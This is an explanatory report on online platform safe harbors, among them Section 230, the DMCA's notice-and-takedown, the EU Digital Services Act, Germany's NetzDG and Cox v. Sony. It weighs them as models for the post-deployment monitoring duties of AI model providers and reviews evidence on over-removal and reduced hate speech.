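# Platform safe harbors as models for the monitoring duties of AI providers

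## What is a safe harbor, and why compare AI providers with online platforms?

A safe harbor is a legal rule that shields a service from liability, usually if it meets stated conditions. The best-known safe harbors protect online intermediaries such as access providers, web hosts, search engines and social networks, which carry, store or index material that others supply. If a user posts a libel or uploads someone else's film, the injured person may want to sue the company whose servers hold it, because the company is easy to find and has money. A safe harbor limits when that suit can succeed.

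American and European lawmakers wrote the main safe harbors between 1996 and 2000. In *AI and digital governance*, Chaudhry says they had three aims: to encourage economic growth and innovation, to protect free speech, and to get intermediaries to deal with illegal content. The third aim is in some tension with the other two, because a company protected from lawsuits has less legal reason to act against such content.

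Model providers, the companies and groups that develop AI models and make them available, now face a version of the same problem. Very many people send requests to a popular model, and a few of them want help with fraud or worse. The provider can see all of this traffic, some of it or none, depending on how it released the model. What should the law require it to watch for, act on and report? Platform law has some thirty years of answers to a similar question, and the answers differ enough from one another to be worth comparing. (Whether the existing shields already cover what a model writes is a separate and unsettled matter.)

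### The moderation dilemma

American defamation law had long distinguished publishers from distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a libel it repeats as if it had written it. A distributor, such as a library or a newsstand, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was circulating. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), a legal overview for the US Congress, describes how two trial courts in the 1990s had to decide whether an online service was a publisher or a distributor.

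CompuServe sold subscribers access to an "electronic library" with more than 150 forums. One forum carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism, which had called a competing service a "new start-up scam". CompuServe did not write or pay for the newsletter. An independent firm managed the forum under contract and had its own contract with the newsletter's publisher. The publisher uploaded each issue directly to CompuServe's computers, where subscribers could read it immediately. CompuServe said it had never received a complaint. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York treated CompuServe as a distributor and ended the claims against it without a trial.

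Prodigy, a rival with at least two million subscribers, marketed itself as a family-oriented network. Its software screened every posting for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" could delete messages that broke the guidelines. When postings on its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. Prodigy replied that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court, still held that Prodigy was a publisher. The court reasoned that Prodigy had made a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control", and that this choice exposed it to greater liability than CompuServe.

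Together the rulings put a service that moderated in a worse position than one that did not look. Deleting some bad messages made Prodigy legally responsible for the ones it missed. The New York judge anticipated the objection that this would discourage moderation, but thought networks would keep control of their boards because customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the added risk. Christopher Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a member of Congress, disagreed. In the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Section 230*, a retrospective on the law, he calls the result a "perverse incentive". Congress changed the law the following year, before either view could be tested.

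The dilemma was perhaps less settled than its later fame suggests. It rested on two trial-court decisions that did not bind courts elsewhere, and ignorance was only a partial defense, because a distributor had reason to know once a complaint arrived. But wherever liability depends on knowledge or control, monitoring increases legal risk. A model provider gains such knowledge when it reviews its users' prompts, so it matters how each legal regime reduced that risk.

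### Immunity: Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Act in 1996. Under subsection (c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" counts as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied. Courts have read "interactive computer service" broadly enough to include Google, Facebook, web hosts and even libraries. An "information content provider" is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can be both, so a review site is protected for what its users write but not for what its own staff write.

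Under (c)(1), a court therefore protects a defendant only if the defendant provides or uses such a service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else.

Subsection (c)(2) directly addresses the problem Prodigy faced. It protects a service that voluntarily and in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It also protects those who supply filtering tools. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have also applied (c)(1), which has no good-faith requirement, to decisions to remove material.

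Section 230 might still have allowed liability after notice, but a federal appeals court ruled that out in 1997 in Zeran v. America Online. An unknown user had posted an advertisement on AOL for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number as the contact. Zeran received threatening calls and complained to AOL, which removed the advertisement, but a similar one took its place. He argued that once AOL had been told about the advertisements, it was a distributor with knowledge of them and had a duty to remove them and screen for new ones. The court rejected this argument, and other appeals courts largely followed, though some recent decisions suggest that courts are moving away from its reading of the law.

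Section 230 counts as an immunity because its protection does not depend on removing material after notice. A service can learn of a defamatory post, leave it up and keep its protection. The exceptions are federal criminal law, intellectual property, certain communications-privacy laws and, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims. Outside these exceptions, Congress and the courts have removed almost all the liability risk for services, whether or not they monitor what users post.

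### Notice-and-takedown: section 512

Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law, so Congress wrote a separate rule for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes the act as a "grand bargain" between the content industries and internet companies. The DMCA is the model for notice-and-takedown, under which a service keeps its protection from liability only if it removes unlawful material after someone notifies it.

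GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the official text, lists the conditions for hosts in section 512(c). The host must not know that the material infringes copyright or be aware of facts that make the infringement apparent. If it gains such knowledge, it must remove the material "expeditiously". It must not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. It must also name an agent to receive complaints and act expeditiously on valid ones.

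A valid notice identifies the copyrighted work, the allegedly infringing material and where to find it. It also includes a signature, contact details, a statement of good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and a statement that the notice is accurate. The complainant swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority to act for the copyright owner, but a user who wants the material back must swear, under the same penalty, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, and must consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. To keep its protection against that user's claims, the host must then restore the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has gone to court. The host never has to decide who is right, and removal is the safe course for it whatever the merits of the complaint.

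Under section 512(i), a service must also meet two conditions to qualify for a safe harbor. It must adopt and reasonably implement a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", and tell its users about the policy. Congress did not define those circumstances or say how many infringements make someone a repeat infringer. The service must also accommodate "standard technical measures" for identifying or protecting works, but only measures that copyright owners and service providers have developed by broad consensus.

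Under section 512(m) of the DMCA, a host does not have to monitor its service or seek out infringement to be protected, except as part of a standard technical measure. This eases the dilemma by making searches largely unnecessary, because hosts normally learn of infringement from notices sent to their agent. A host that does search and finds infringement still has to act on it.

### Notice and action: the Digital Services Act

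The European Union extended platforms' conditional protection from liability to all kinds of illegal content, first in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and now in the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, a 2025 book chapter, the DSA has applied in full since February 17, 2024. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists it as in force.

Article 6, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2022), frees a host from liability for what users store as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal content, or acts promptly once it does. The protection does not apply if the user acts under the host's authority or control. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* (2025) reports that the EU's Court of Justice, in cases on the earlier directive, reserved the exemption for intermediaries in a "neutral" role and denied it to those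 whose "active" role gave them knowledge or control of the material.

European law calls its complaint procedure "notice and action". Under Article 16, every host must offer an easy electronic way for anyone to report specific illegal items, with reasons and an exact location. The host does have to judge whether the reported item is illegal. A notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could recognize the illegality "without a detailed legal examination", so a vague or legally difficult complaint does not by itself remove the host's protection from liability. The host must tell the complainant what it decided and, if it restricts the material, give the uploader reasons.

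Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act addresses the problem raised by Prodigy, in which moderating content exposed a host to liability. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its protection solely because it investigates on its own initiative, in good faith and with diligence. This protection is narrower than the American one because what the host finds can still count as knowledge under Article 6.

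Article 8 then bars states from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor their users' material for unlawful content or to search for signs of illegal activity. The article does not stop a service from choosing to scan everything it holds. Recital 30, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recitals DSA 30*, leaves room for monitoring duties "in a specific case" and for orders from national authorities. Article 18 imposes a reporting duty that is compatible with the ban. A host that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or the courts, but it has no duty to search for such information.

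The DSA also has a tier for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services, including effects on elections, public health and fundamental rights. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as changing the service's design.

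### Three ways a model reaches its users

AI regulation in Europe grew out of a different tradition. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that lawmakers since the 1990s had mostly held digital services liable only after an actual breach of law. The EU's AI Act, still a draft when they wrote, instead imposes duties in advance, as product safety law does. On that view, a model provider looks more like a manufacturer than a host. The comparison has some merit, since the provider builds the model that composes the answer. But a provider that runs the model itself handles every use of it on its own machines, which few manufacturers do with their products.

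That makes post-deployment monitoring possible. Post-deployment monitoring means tracking how people use a released model and what harm results, and acting on the findings. How much of this a provider can do depends on how users get access to the model.

In its own app, the provider is in roughly the same position as Prodigy was, with better tools. It receives every prompt and generates every answer. It usually also has the user's email address, conversation history, and perhaps payment details, though privacy law and its own terms limit what it may keep and who may read it. It can refuse a request before generating any harmful text, add a filter, suspend a user, or replace the model for everyone overnight. It cannot see what the user does with an answer or know whether the user's stated purpose was true.

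An API is an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. A deployer is a business that builds a product on the model and deals with the end users. Suppose a language school builds a tutoring app this way. The provider knows the school as its customer and can see the requests and answers, unless their contract restricts that. It usually can't tell the pupils apart unless the school passes along an identifier for each. The provider can still change the model, filter its output or cut the school off, but closing the school's account over one pupil's misconduct shuts out all the others. The school can block that pupil but cannot alter the model. CompuServe's chain of contracts was somewhat similar. Kretschmer and colleagues also want the law to divide liability carefully between developers and deployers, but they would divide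 it by the source of the harm, such as data that is outdated because the world changed or data that someone deliberately altered to change the model's results.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public. Its provider sees no prompts, accounts or end users. At most it sees download counts on a model host (a site that distributes models uploaded by others, such as Hugging Face), published modified versions, and whatever reaches the press or researchers. The provider can release a corrected version or ask the host to remove the file, but copies already downloaded keep working, and their holders can retrain them to weaken the safeguards. If another company runs the model as a service, that company can see its own users' prompts. A provider may also use all three routes for the same model, but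 it then learns little about the downloaded copies from what it sees in the app.

Each of the five mechanisms that platform law offers for governing AI providers presupposes something about the service.

| Mechanism | Example in platform law | What it presupposes about the service |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Section 230(c)(1) | Someone else created the material, and the service only carries or displays it |
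| Notice | DMCA section 512(c); DSA Articles 6 and 16 | The material stays in a place that an outsider can find and point to, and the service can remove it |
| Account closure | DMCA section 512(i) | The service can tie violations to an account and keep the same person from simply opening another |
| Reporting to authorities | DSA Article 18 | The service becomes aware of suspected crimes and holds information that helps the police act |
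| Systemic-risk duties | DSA Articles 33 to 35 | One company controls the design of the whole service, can observe how people use it, and can change it after launch |

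## How well did copyright notice-and-takedown work?

Most research on content removal concerns copyright, because that is where data is available. In 2002 Google began sending the complaints it received about search results to a public archive, now called Lumen. Erickson and Kretschmer, who reviewed the evidence in 2021 for the British copyright research centre CREATe, note that the archive covers only a few large American companies. It also omits infringements that nobody reported. Researchers can therefore check whether a notice was sound far more easily than measure how much piracy the system prevented.

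### The path of a notice

When someone uploads a video that contains a record label's song, the label probably relies on a firm it hires, called a rights enforcement organization, to find it. The firm's software searches the web for matches and fills in the hosting site's complaint form with the song's title, the video's address and the statements that section 512(c) requires. An employee at a small site compares the video with the complaint, while software may do all the checking at a very large one. The site then removes the video and tells the uploader.

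An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake, perhaps because the video is a parody or the software confused two songs with the same title, can send a counter-notice, which the site forwards to the record label. The site then waits ten business days to see whether the label sues before it restores the video. Even a plainly mistaken removal therefore lasts two weeks after the uploader objects, which is a long time for a video about that week's news.

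If a copyright complaint goes to a search engine, the engine removes the page from its results, but the page stays online. Much of what researchers know about notice-and-takedown comes from such complaints.

### How many notices were wrong?

The fullest study is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield. They confidentially surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. They also drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests that Lumen received over six months, most of them about Google Web Search, and reviewed it by hand with graduate legal researchers at Berkeley. The sample contained about 2,000 requests, according to *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), which summarizes the study for WILMap, a Stanford site about liability law. Enforcement firms, trade associations and other agents had sent 91.8%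 of them, and all appeared to be automated.

Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity. One request in 25 targeted a page that did not match the work at all. For example, a sender acting for the musician Usher targeted a page with "The Fall of the House of Usher". If the sample is representative, about 4.5 million requests in those six months had this fault. Another 15% or so did not clearly identify the work or the material. About 7% raised a question of fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism or parody. Some requests named sites that had already shut down.

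These faults vary in seriousness. A request about a dead site harms nobody, a vague one may still point to a pirated film, and a court might decide a fair use question either way. So the 4.2% of plain mismatches is the safest estimate of outright error, and 30% is closer to the share that a careful reviewer would want to recheck. The true error rate could also be higher, since the reviewers judged each request from the notice and the page, which rarely show whether the sender owns the copyright. Google and the Sloan Foundation helped pay for the work, though Urban and colleagues say that neither funder directed it or saw results before publication.

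A separate review covered requests to Google Image Search. There were only 33,409, mostly from individuals and small businesses who wrote their own complaints, and 70% raised serious doubts about their validity. One person had sent 53% of the requests, and the reviewers thought all of that person's were probably invalid. Without this sender, the doubtful share falls to 38%, according to WILMap, which is still higher than the share for automated requests. Some people used the form for grievances unrelated to copyright, or claimed pictures they may not have owned.

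Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren (2018) found a similar pattern in requests to Google to remove 9,890 addresses on Israel's .il domain from search. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's summary, 66% of the requests did not concern copyright infringement, and most of those came from a single abusive sender trying to suppress damage to a reputation. Among the real copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringement and 5% probably did not. One sender can evidently skew a whole dataset, so an average error rate means little unless the senders are known.

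Erickson and Kretschmer think accuracy has improved since Google introduced structured web forms and a program for trusted senders. That is plausible for formal defects, because a form can block complaints that lack a title, but it can't be used to determine whether a video is a parody.

### What services did with doubtful notices

A bad takedown request does damage only if the service grants it, so over-removal needs to be measured separately. Over-removal means removing lawful material because that is cheaper or safer for the service than checking it. Several researchers measured it with test uploads.

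In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten Dutch internet providers and posted a famous 19th-century political essay that was long out of copyright. It then complained to each provider, under another name, that the essay infringed copyright. Seven of the ten removed it. Oxford researchers ran a similar test on a British and an American provider, using a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, also in the public domain. The British provider removed the passage without question, while the American one asked for the formal statements that the DMCA requires, including the one under penalty of perjury. Rishabh Dara sent increasingly unreasonable takedown requests to intermediaries in India. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society reports that they removed material on clearly invalid grounds, and sometimes removed material that the request had not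 mentioned.

The first two tests are old and small, and no provider in the Dutch test was subject to American law. Still, the Oxford result suggests that formalities deter at least the laziest abuse. There is also American evidence of over-removal. Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter's 2006 review covered only copyright complaints that Google had accepted, and 31% of those had significant validity problems. Ten years later, most of the small services that Urban and colleagues interviewed said they removed material even when they doubted the claim.

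Services remove lawful material mostly because leaving up infringing material puts more money at risk. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, whereas a service that removes a lawful video loses one user's video. Some companies resist bad requests more than these incentives predict. The compiler of the Stanford list, who worked on removals at Google for years, says larger companies make a real effort to catch requests made in bad faith. In the interviews, services that took on more cost or risk to resist abuse typically did so because of their company culture.

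### Why users seldom object

Congress meant the counter-notice to correct such mistakes. Urban and colleagues found none in either of their samples, and many of the services they interviewed had never received one. One sender of takedown notices could recall seven counter-notices. Five concerned real errors, and two came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites whose operators presumably felt safe from American courts.

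Given the error rates above, the small number of counter-notices more likely means that users give up than that few removals are mistaken. In a 2019 survey, Jon Penney asked 1,296 people how they would react if a service removed something of theirs after a legal complaint. Only 34% said they would contest a removal they believed was wrong. Women were less willing than men to do so, as were people with strong worries about privacy. A counter-notice gives the user's name and address to the complainant. Seventy-two percent said a removal would make them less likely to share things they had made themselves.

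People answering hypothetical questions may exaggerate, and a 2020 French government survey had different results. Of the users who had had an upload blocked, 58% had challenged the most recent decision, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. Perhaps users find a platform's own appeal button less frightening than a sworn statement that accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The 56% success rate can't be applied to all blocked uploads, because users with a good case are presumably the most likely to appeal.

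There is also some direct evidence of a chilling effect. Researchers at the Citizens and Technology Lab and Citizen Lab followed nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts that had received a DMCA notice and found that they posted 3.2% fewer tweets afterwards. The drop is statistically significant but small. The researchers counted tweets without analyzing their content, so part of the drop could be a decline in infringing posts, which the law is supposed to deter.

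Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran an experiment that tried to fix the incentives of both platforms and creators. In the baseline condition, participants acting as the platform removed too much, and those acting as creators seldom objected. The researchers then added an outside referee and required creators to put down a deposit to challenge a removal. If the referee agreed with the creator, the creator got the deposit back and the platform paid for the review. If a review costs $50, for example, a creator with a weak case expects to lose $50 and doesn't appeal, while one with a strong case expects to pay nothing. The platform faces a $50 charge whenever it removes something lawful and the creator appeals, which discourages blanket removal. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, creators took part more and the number of correctly judged cases rose significantly. Erickson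 and Kretschmer report that creators also earned more overall.

The result depends on a referee who is usually right and on creators who can afford to leave a deposit while they wait. It also comes from an experiment with simplified choices, not from a platform with millions of disputes. But it does show that the counter-notice fails because a mistaken removal costs the service nothing under the DMCA. Urban and colleagues would rather put the cost on the sender of the notice. They recommend that complainants swear that the claim itself is accurate, that users find it easier to win damages for bogus notices, and that Congress abolish the ten-day wait.

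### What rightsholders and services gained

Notice-and-takedown was cheap for copyright owners, and they used it heavily. Google received 734 notices between March 2002 and August 2005. Erickson and Kretschmer report that by June 2021, copyright owners had asked Google to remove more than 5 billion search results. The growth came from software, which large rightsholders and their agents began to use on a large scale around 2009. No court could handle even a fraction of these claims. The rightsholders whom Urban and colleagues interviewed called notice-and-takedown central to their enforcement.

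The same rightsholders all called notice-and-takedown inadequate against large-scale piracy. Somebody can upload a removed film again the next day, and the owner then has to find it and send another notice. Foreign sites whose business depends on infringement ignore the notices. More than two thirds of the Web Search requests concerned file-sharing sites, and removing a search link leaves the file on the site. The five billion requests are therefore evidence that the tool is easy to use but did not end large-scale piracy.

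One benefit of notice-and-takedown is that owners can choose to leave copies up, because the law leaves it to them to complain. Paul Heald found in 2015 that 77% of a set of older songs still in copyright were available on YouTube, whereas only 27% of *New York Times* bestsellers from the same period were still available. Erickson and Kretschmer take this as a sign that owners will often tolerate a copy they would never have paid to publish themselves.

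Online services value the section 512 safe harbor, which one of them described to Urban and colleagues as the "foundational legal enabler of online services". A site with a million users' uploads cannot check the copyright in each, and with damages of up to $150,000 a work, a few hundred infringing uploads could bankrupt it. The safe harbor replaces that unknown liability with the cost of staff who answer notices. These companies have an interest in keeping the law, but the copyright owners in the study agreed that both sides had built their operations around it.

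Hardly anyone has measured how often services leave infringing material up after a valid notice. The DMCA does not require services to publish the notices they receive or how they respond, and much of the research comes from academics and advocates who worry about free expression. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society acknowledges this bias in its own list of research and asks for data from rightsholders and people who have been defamed. Lawsuits provide isolated examples. Van der Sar's *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* reports that the American broadcaster DISH accused a Ukrainian hosting company, Virtual Systems, of ignoring more than 500 notices about pirated television. The company had advertised its servers as "DMCA Ignored". This case is extreme, and nobody knows how common milder ones are. Researchers have studied wrongful removals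 for twenty years but have hardly studied failures to remove, so it is too early to conclude that the system mainly removes too much.

### From notices to filters

The interviews also showed that services no longer all run the same system, and Urban and colleagues sorted them into three groups. Most were "DMCA Classic" services, which receive dozens or hundreds of notices a year and have people read them. "DMCA Auto" services receive hundreds of thousands or millions and use software to process nearly all of them. "DMCA Plus" services take measures that the statute does not require, mainly filtering.

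The simplest filter computes a short code, called a hash, from a file the service has removed, and blocks any later file with the same code. Changing the file slightly defeats it. Fingerprinting systems such as YouTube's Content ID compare the sound or picture instead, so they also catch altered copies. Some services also let trusted senders delete material directly, sometimes with no formal notice, review or message to the user.

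When enforcement firms automated their searches, the largest services received too many notices for people to read. They began processing notices with software, which made it easy for senders to submit more. Urban and colleagues thought that services with automated takedown ("Auto") tended to "collapse" into those that also filtered uploads ("Plus"), since blocking a file at upload takes less work than removing it repeatedly, but they had studied too few services to be sure. Although section 512(m) does not require hosts to monitor, some of the biggest ended up monitoring every upload, in response to the volume of complaints and under private agreements with rightsholders.

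Upload filters and deletion by trusted senders solve part of the rightsholders' problem but weaken the user's position. A user can file a counter-notice only in response to a notice. If a filter blocks the upload or a trusted sender deletes it, the user has only whatever appeal the service offers. Researchers followed 1,839 music parodies on YouTube and found that 40.8% had disappeared within four years, not all for copyright reasons. A later analysis, also in Erickson and Kretschmer, attributed 32.1% of the takedowns to algorithms and 6.4% to manual complaints.

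Filters are also expensive, and small services told the interviewers they feared that courts or lawmakers would eventually expect every service to use them. Urban and colleagues concluded that filtering should stay voluntary. By contrast, Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive moved large upload platforms from a duty to act on notice towards a duty to keep unauthorized works from appearing.

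### Repeat-infringer policies and Cox v. Sony

Removing files one by one does little to stop a person who keeps uploading them, which is why section 512(i) requires a repeat-infringer policy. This policy is the main legal requirement for companies that only provide internet access. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that these companies store nothing, so there is nothing to take down when a complaint arrives.

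Cox Communications, an American access provider with about six million subscribers, shows how such a policy could work. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, published by FindLaw, the music companies' detection firm sent Cox 163,148 notices in roughly two years. Cox said it warned a subscriber after the second notice. After further notices, it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber phoned and listened to a warning. After 13 notices, Cox said, the subscriber could lose the service altogether.

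In the period at issue, Cox closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that notices identified. That could be true even with so few closures, since a warning may be enough for most households, although some may have learned to hide their downloads. An appeals court had already decided in 2018 that Cox could not use the safe harbor because it had no reasonable repeat-infringer policy. Cox therefore lacked that protection when a jury found it liable and awarded the music companies $1 billion.

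On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or that the service is "tailored" to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve accounts that the provider knows are infringing is not enough. The music companies objected that the safe harbor would then have no purpose for access providers. The Court answered that the DMCA only creates defenses, so a provider that fails to meet the conditions loses the defense, but the copyright owner must still prove that the provider is liable.

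Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had destroyed the incentive Congress created. She wrote that access providers could now sell a connection to every known infringer "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement", and Cox's lawyer had conceded that the safe harbor would no longer do anything. She sided with Cox on the narrower ground that it did not know who the infringers were, because a notice identifies a connection, which may serve a family, a coffee shop or a dormitory. Sharing is also an argument against strict account closure in general, since closure punishes everyone on the account.

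She seems to be right about the incentive for access providers. The remaining threat is vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. The Court did not consider it, but the appeals court had already cleared Cox of it because subscribers pay the same monthly fee whatever they do online.

Hosts are in a different position because they keep copies on their own servers. Ochoa argues that they could face both direct and vicarious liability, neither of which requires knowledge or intent. The safe harbor covers both, so hosts still have a strong reason to answer notices and keep the repeat-infringer policy that the safe harbor requires. A later ruling supports this view. Van der Sar reports that a federal judge in Seattle refused Virtual Systems' request to reopen DISH's $42 million judgment against it in light of Cox, partly because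 the judgment also rested on vicarious liability, which Cox did not change.

Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, told Congress in May that the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox v. Sony* had reduced companies' incentives to curb infringement and that lawmakers might want to change the law, according to Complete Music Update's *This may be the "moment" to rewrite copyright law* (2026). Bercu (2026) replies in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* that the Court did not tell access providers to ignore infringement. That is correct, but it does not answer Perlmutter's complaint that companies now have less reason to curb it. Suzanne Hengl, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, expects no "material shift" in online enforcement, because owners can still pursue platforms that disregard copyright.

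Which of them is right depends on what access providers now do with their warning systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress investigate whether companies are abandoning the DMCA's conditions. According to the report, the ruling will probably also make it harder to win suits against AI companies over their users' infringement. If providers are abandoning the conditions, Congress could write a broader rule of secondary liability into the Copyright Act, which would restore the threat of liability that made the safe harbor worth having. Or it could make some of the conditions mandatory, so that a provider would have to close repeat infringers' accounts even if no one could sue it for their infringement.

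## Did deadlines and fines reduce harm, or move it?

Copyright research offers little evidence on whether piracy fell. Some lawmakers have added deadlines and fines to notice-and-takedown rules for hate speech and sexual images, and a few researchers have tried to measure the harm itself before and after these changes. Some also looked for displacement, where harmful activity moves to another service instead of stopping.

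### Germany's 24-hour rule

More than 1.3 million refugees entered Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them rose sharply. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) describe in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* how the justice minister, Heiko Maas, first got Facebook, Google and Twitter to sign a voluntary code on removing hate speech promptly. Several months later, Maas complained that the companies were still not taking user reports seriously enough. Parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in 2017, and its penalties took effect on January 1, 2018.

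NetzDG covered social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. They had to offer a simple way to report posts that broke German criminal law, remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a report, and decide harder cases within seven days. They also had to publish figures twice a year on the complaints they received. They did not have to search for hate speech themselves, so the act was still a form of notice-and-takedown.

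Jiménez Durán and colleagues put the maximum fine at €50 million. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko 2021, revised 2023) gives the statute's figure of €5 million, which a general rule of German law multiplies by ten for companies. A company risked a fine only for systematically failing to run its complaint system properly, not for one wrong decision about a post. By September 2021 only one fine had become final, the €5 million Facebook paid for a faulty compliance report. If the law changed anything, it did so mainly through the threat of fines.

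### Did hate fall?

Hate speech on Twitter might have declined after 2018 anyway, as the refugee crisis receded. To separate the law's effect from such trends, both teams used difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in a group the law affects with the change over the same period in a group it affects less or not at all. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between their changes is the effect of the law.

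Andres and Slivko compared German followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) with followers of its Austrian counterpart who lived outside Germany. Both groups wrote in German on Twitter under the same house rules, but only users in Germany could file a NetzDG complaint. Google's Perspective software scored each tweet for hatefulness. In tweets about migration and religion, the average intensity of hate fell by 6% to 11% and the number of hateful tweets fell by 11%, or about one tweet per user every three months. Tweets on other subjects did not change.

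The December 2021 draft of Andres and Slivko reported a similar-looking range, 6% to 10%, but as a share of a standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. The drop itself was about two percentage points in both versions. The estimated reduction in the number of hateful tweets grew slightly between drafts, from 10% to 11%.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared users within Germany, using 811,332 tweets that contained the German word for refugee. They looked at whether tweets changed more among users who had been the most toxic before the law. Toxicity fell by 19% among the most toxic quarter of users and by about 5% among AfD followers. The larger drop is roughly the difference between a tweet demanding the removal of "refugee scum" from Germany and a milder one making the same demand, that these refugees should get out.

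The 5% is the safer figure because it comes from people selected for following the AfD, not for the toxicity of their tweets. People selected for unusually toxic tweets in one period will tend to post milder ones in the next, with or without a new law.

Neither team could see tweets that had already disappeared, so neither could separate deletion by Twitter from restraint by users. Andres and Slivko attribute their result to self-censorship, but they also cite a field experiment by Jiménez Durán, who found no sign of self-censorship among users whose tweets Twitter had deleted. In that experiment, Twitter removed only 3.5% of reported hateful tweets and 2.1% of unreported ones. With so few deletions, it is not obvious how the law produced the decline.

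### Did violence fall?

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also studied 10,080 anti-refugee incidents between 2016 and 2019, most of them damage to refugees' homes. If online hate contributes to attacks, a law against it should reduce them most where many people had been seeing it. The researchers therefore estimated how many residents of each of 4,466 municipalities followed the AfD on Facebook. They found that for every standard deviation of additional AfD followers per resident, a municipality had about 1% fewer attacks than it would have had if it had followed the trend elsewhere.

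This estimate barely changed as the paper developed. Schwarz, Jiménez Durán and Müller (2022) reported a reduction of 0.8 percentage points in their first draft, and Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023) reported 0.9 in the next. The number of tweets in their data changed far more, from 484,592 to 346,167 and then to 811,332, while the drop in toxicity among AfD followers went from 4% in the 2023 abstract to about 5%. The stability of the results is reassuring about the calculations, but it can't replace another team repeating the work on different data.

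A comparison between towns cannot give a national total, so the researchers also built a synthetic control, a weighted average of 21 other countries chosen to match Germany's hate-crime record before the law as closely as possible. After the law took effect, Germany had roughly 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic control. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between towns, because countries record hate crimes differently and few had a refugee crisis like Germany's.

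NetzDG does not seem to have changed attitudes toward refugees. A German household survey asked the same people about refugees in 2016 and 2018, and active social media users had not become more favorable than non-users. The law's effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, so the researchers think the law made it harder to organize violence online.

People who still want to organize can try another service. Users did not leave the regulated platforms in general. The platforms' number of German users grew by an estimated 8.1% relative to sites such as Netflix and Wikipedia and to the same platforms abroad. However, the traffic data were too imprecise to show whether banned extremists moved to small sites, where one would expect them to go. The fall in attacks suggests that, if they did move, the new sites did not fully replace what they had lost on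 Facebook.

### Did NetzDG remove too much?

Critics expected a short deadline and a large fine to make companies delete content before considering it carefully. Alkiviadou (2025) argues in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights* that NetzDG and the Digital Services Act endanger free expression because they hand decisions about speech to private companies. The copyright studies found over-removal, which gives some reason to worry.

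Twitter took no action on the vast majority of NetzDG reports, apparently because most of the posts were lawful, according to research that Andres and Slivko review. The available figures thus do not show mass deletion on request. The multi-step form may have discouraged careless complaints, because users had to choose the section of the criminal code that the post violated and acknowledge that a wrongful report itself broke Twitter's rules.

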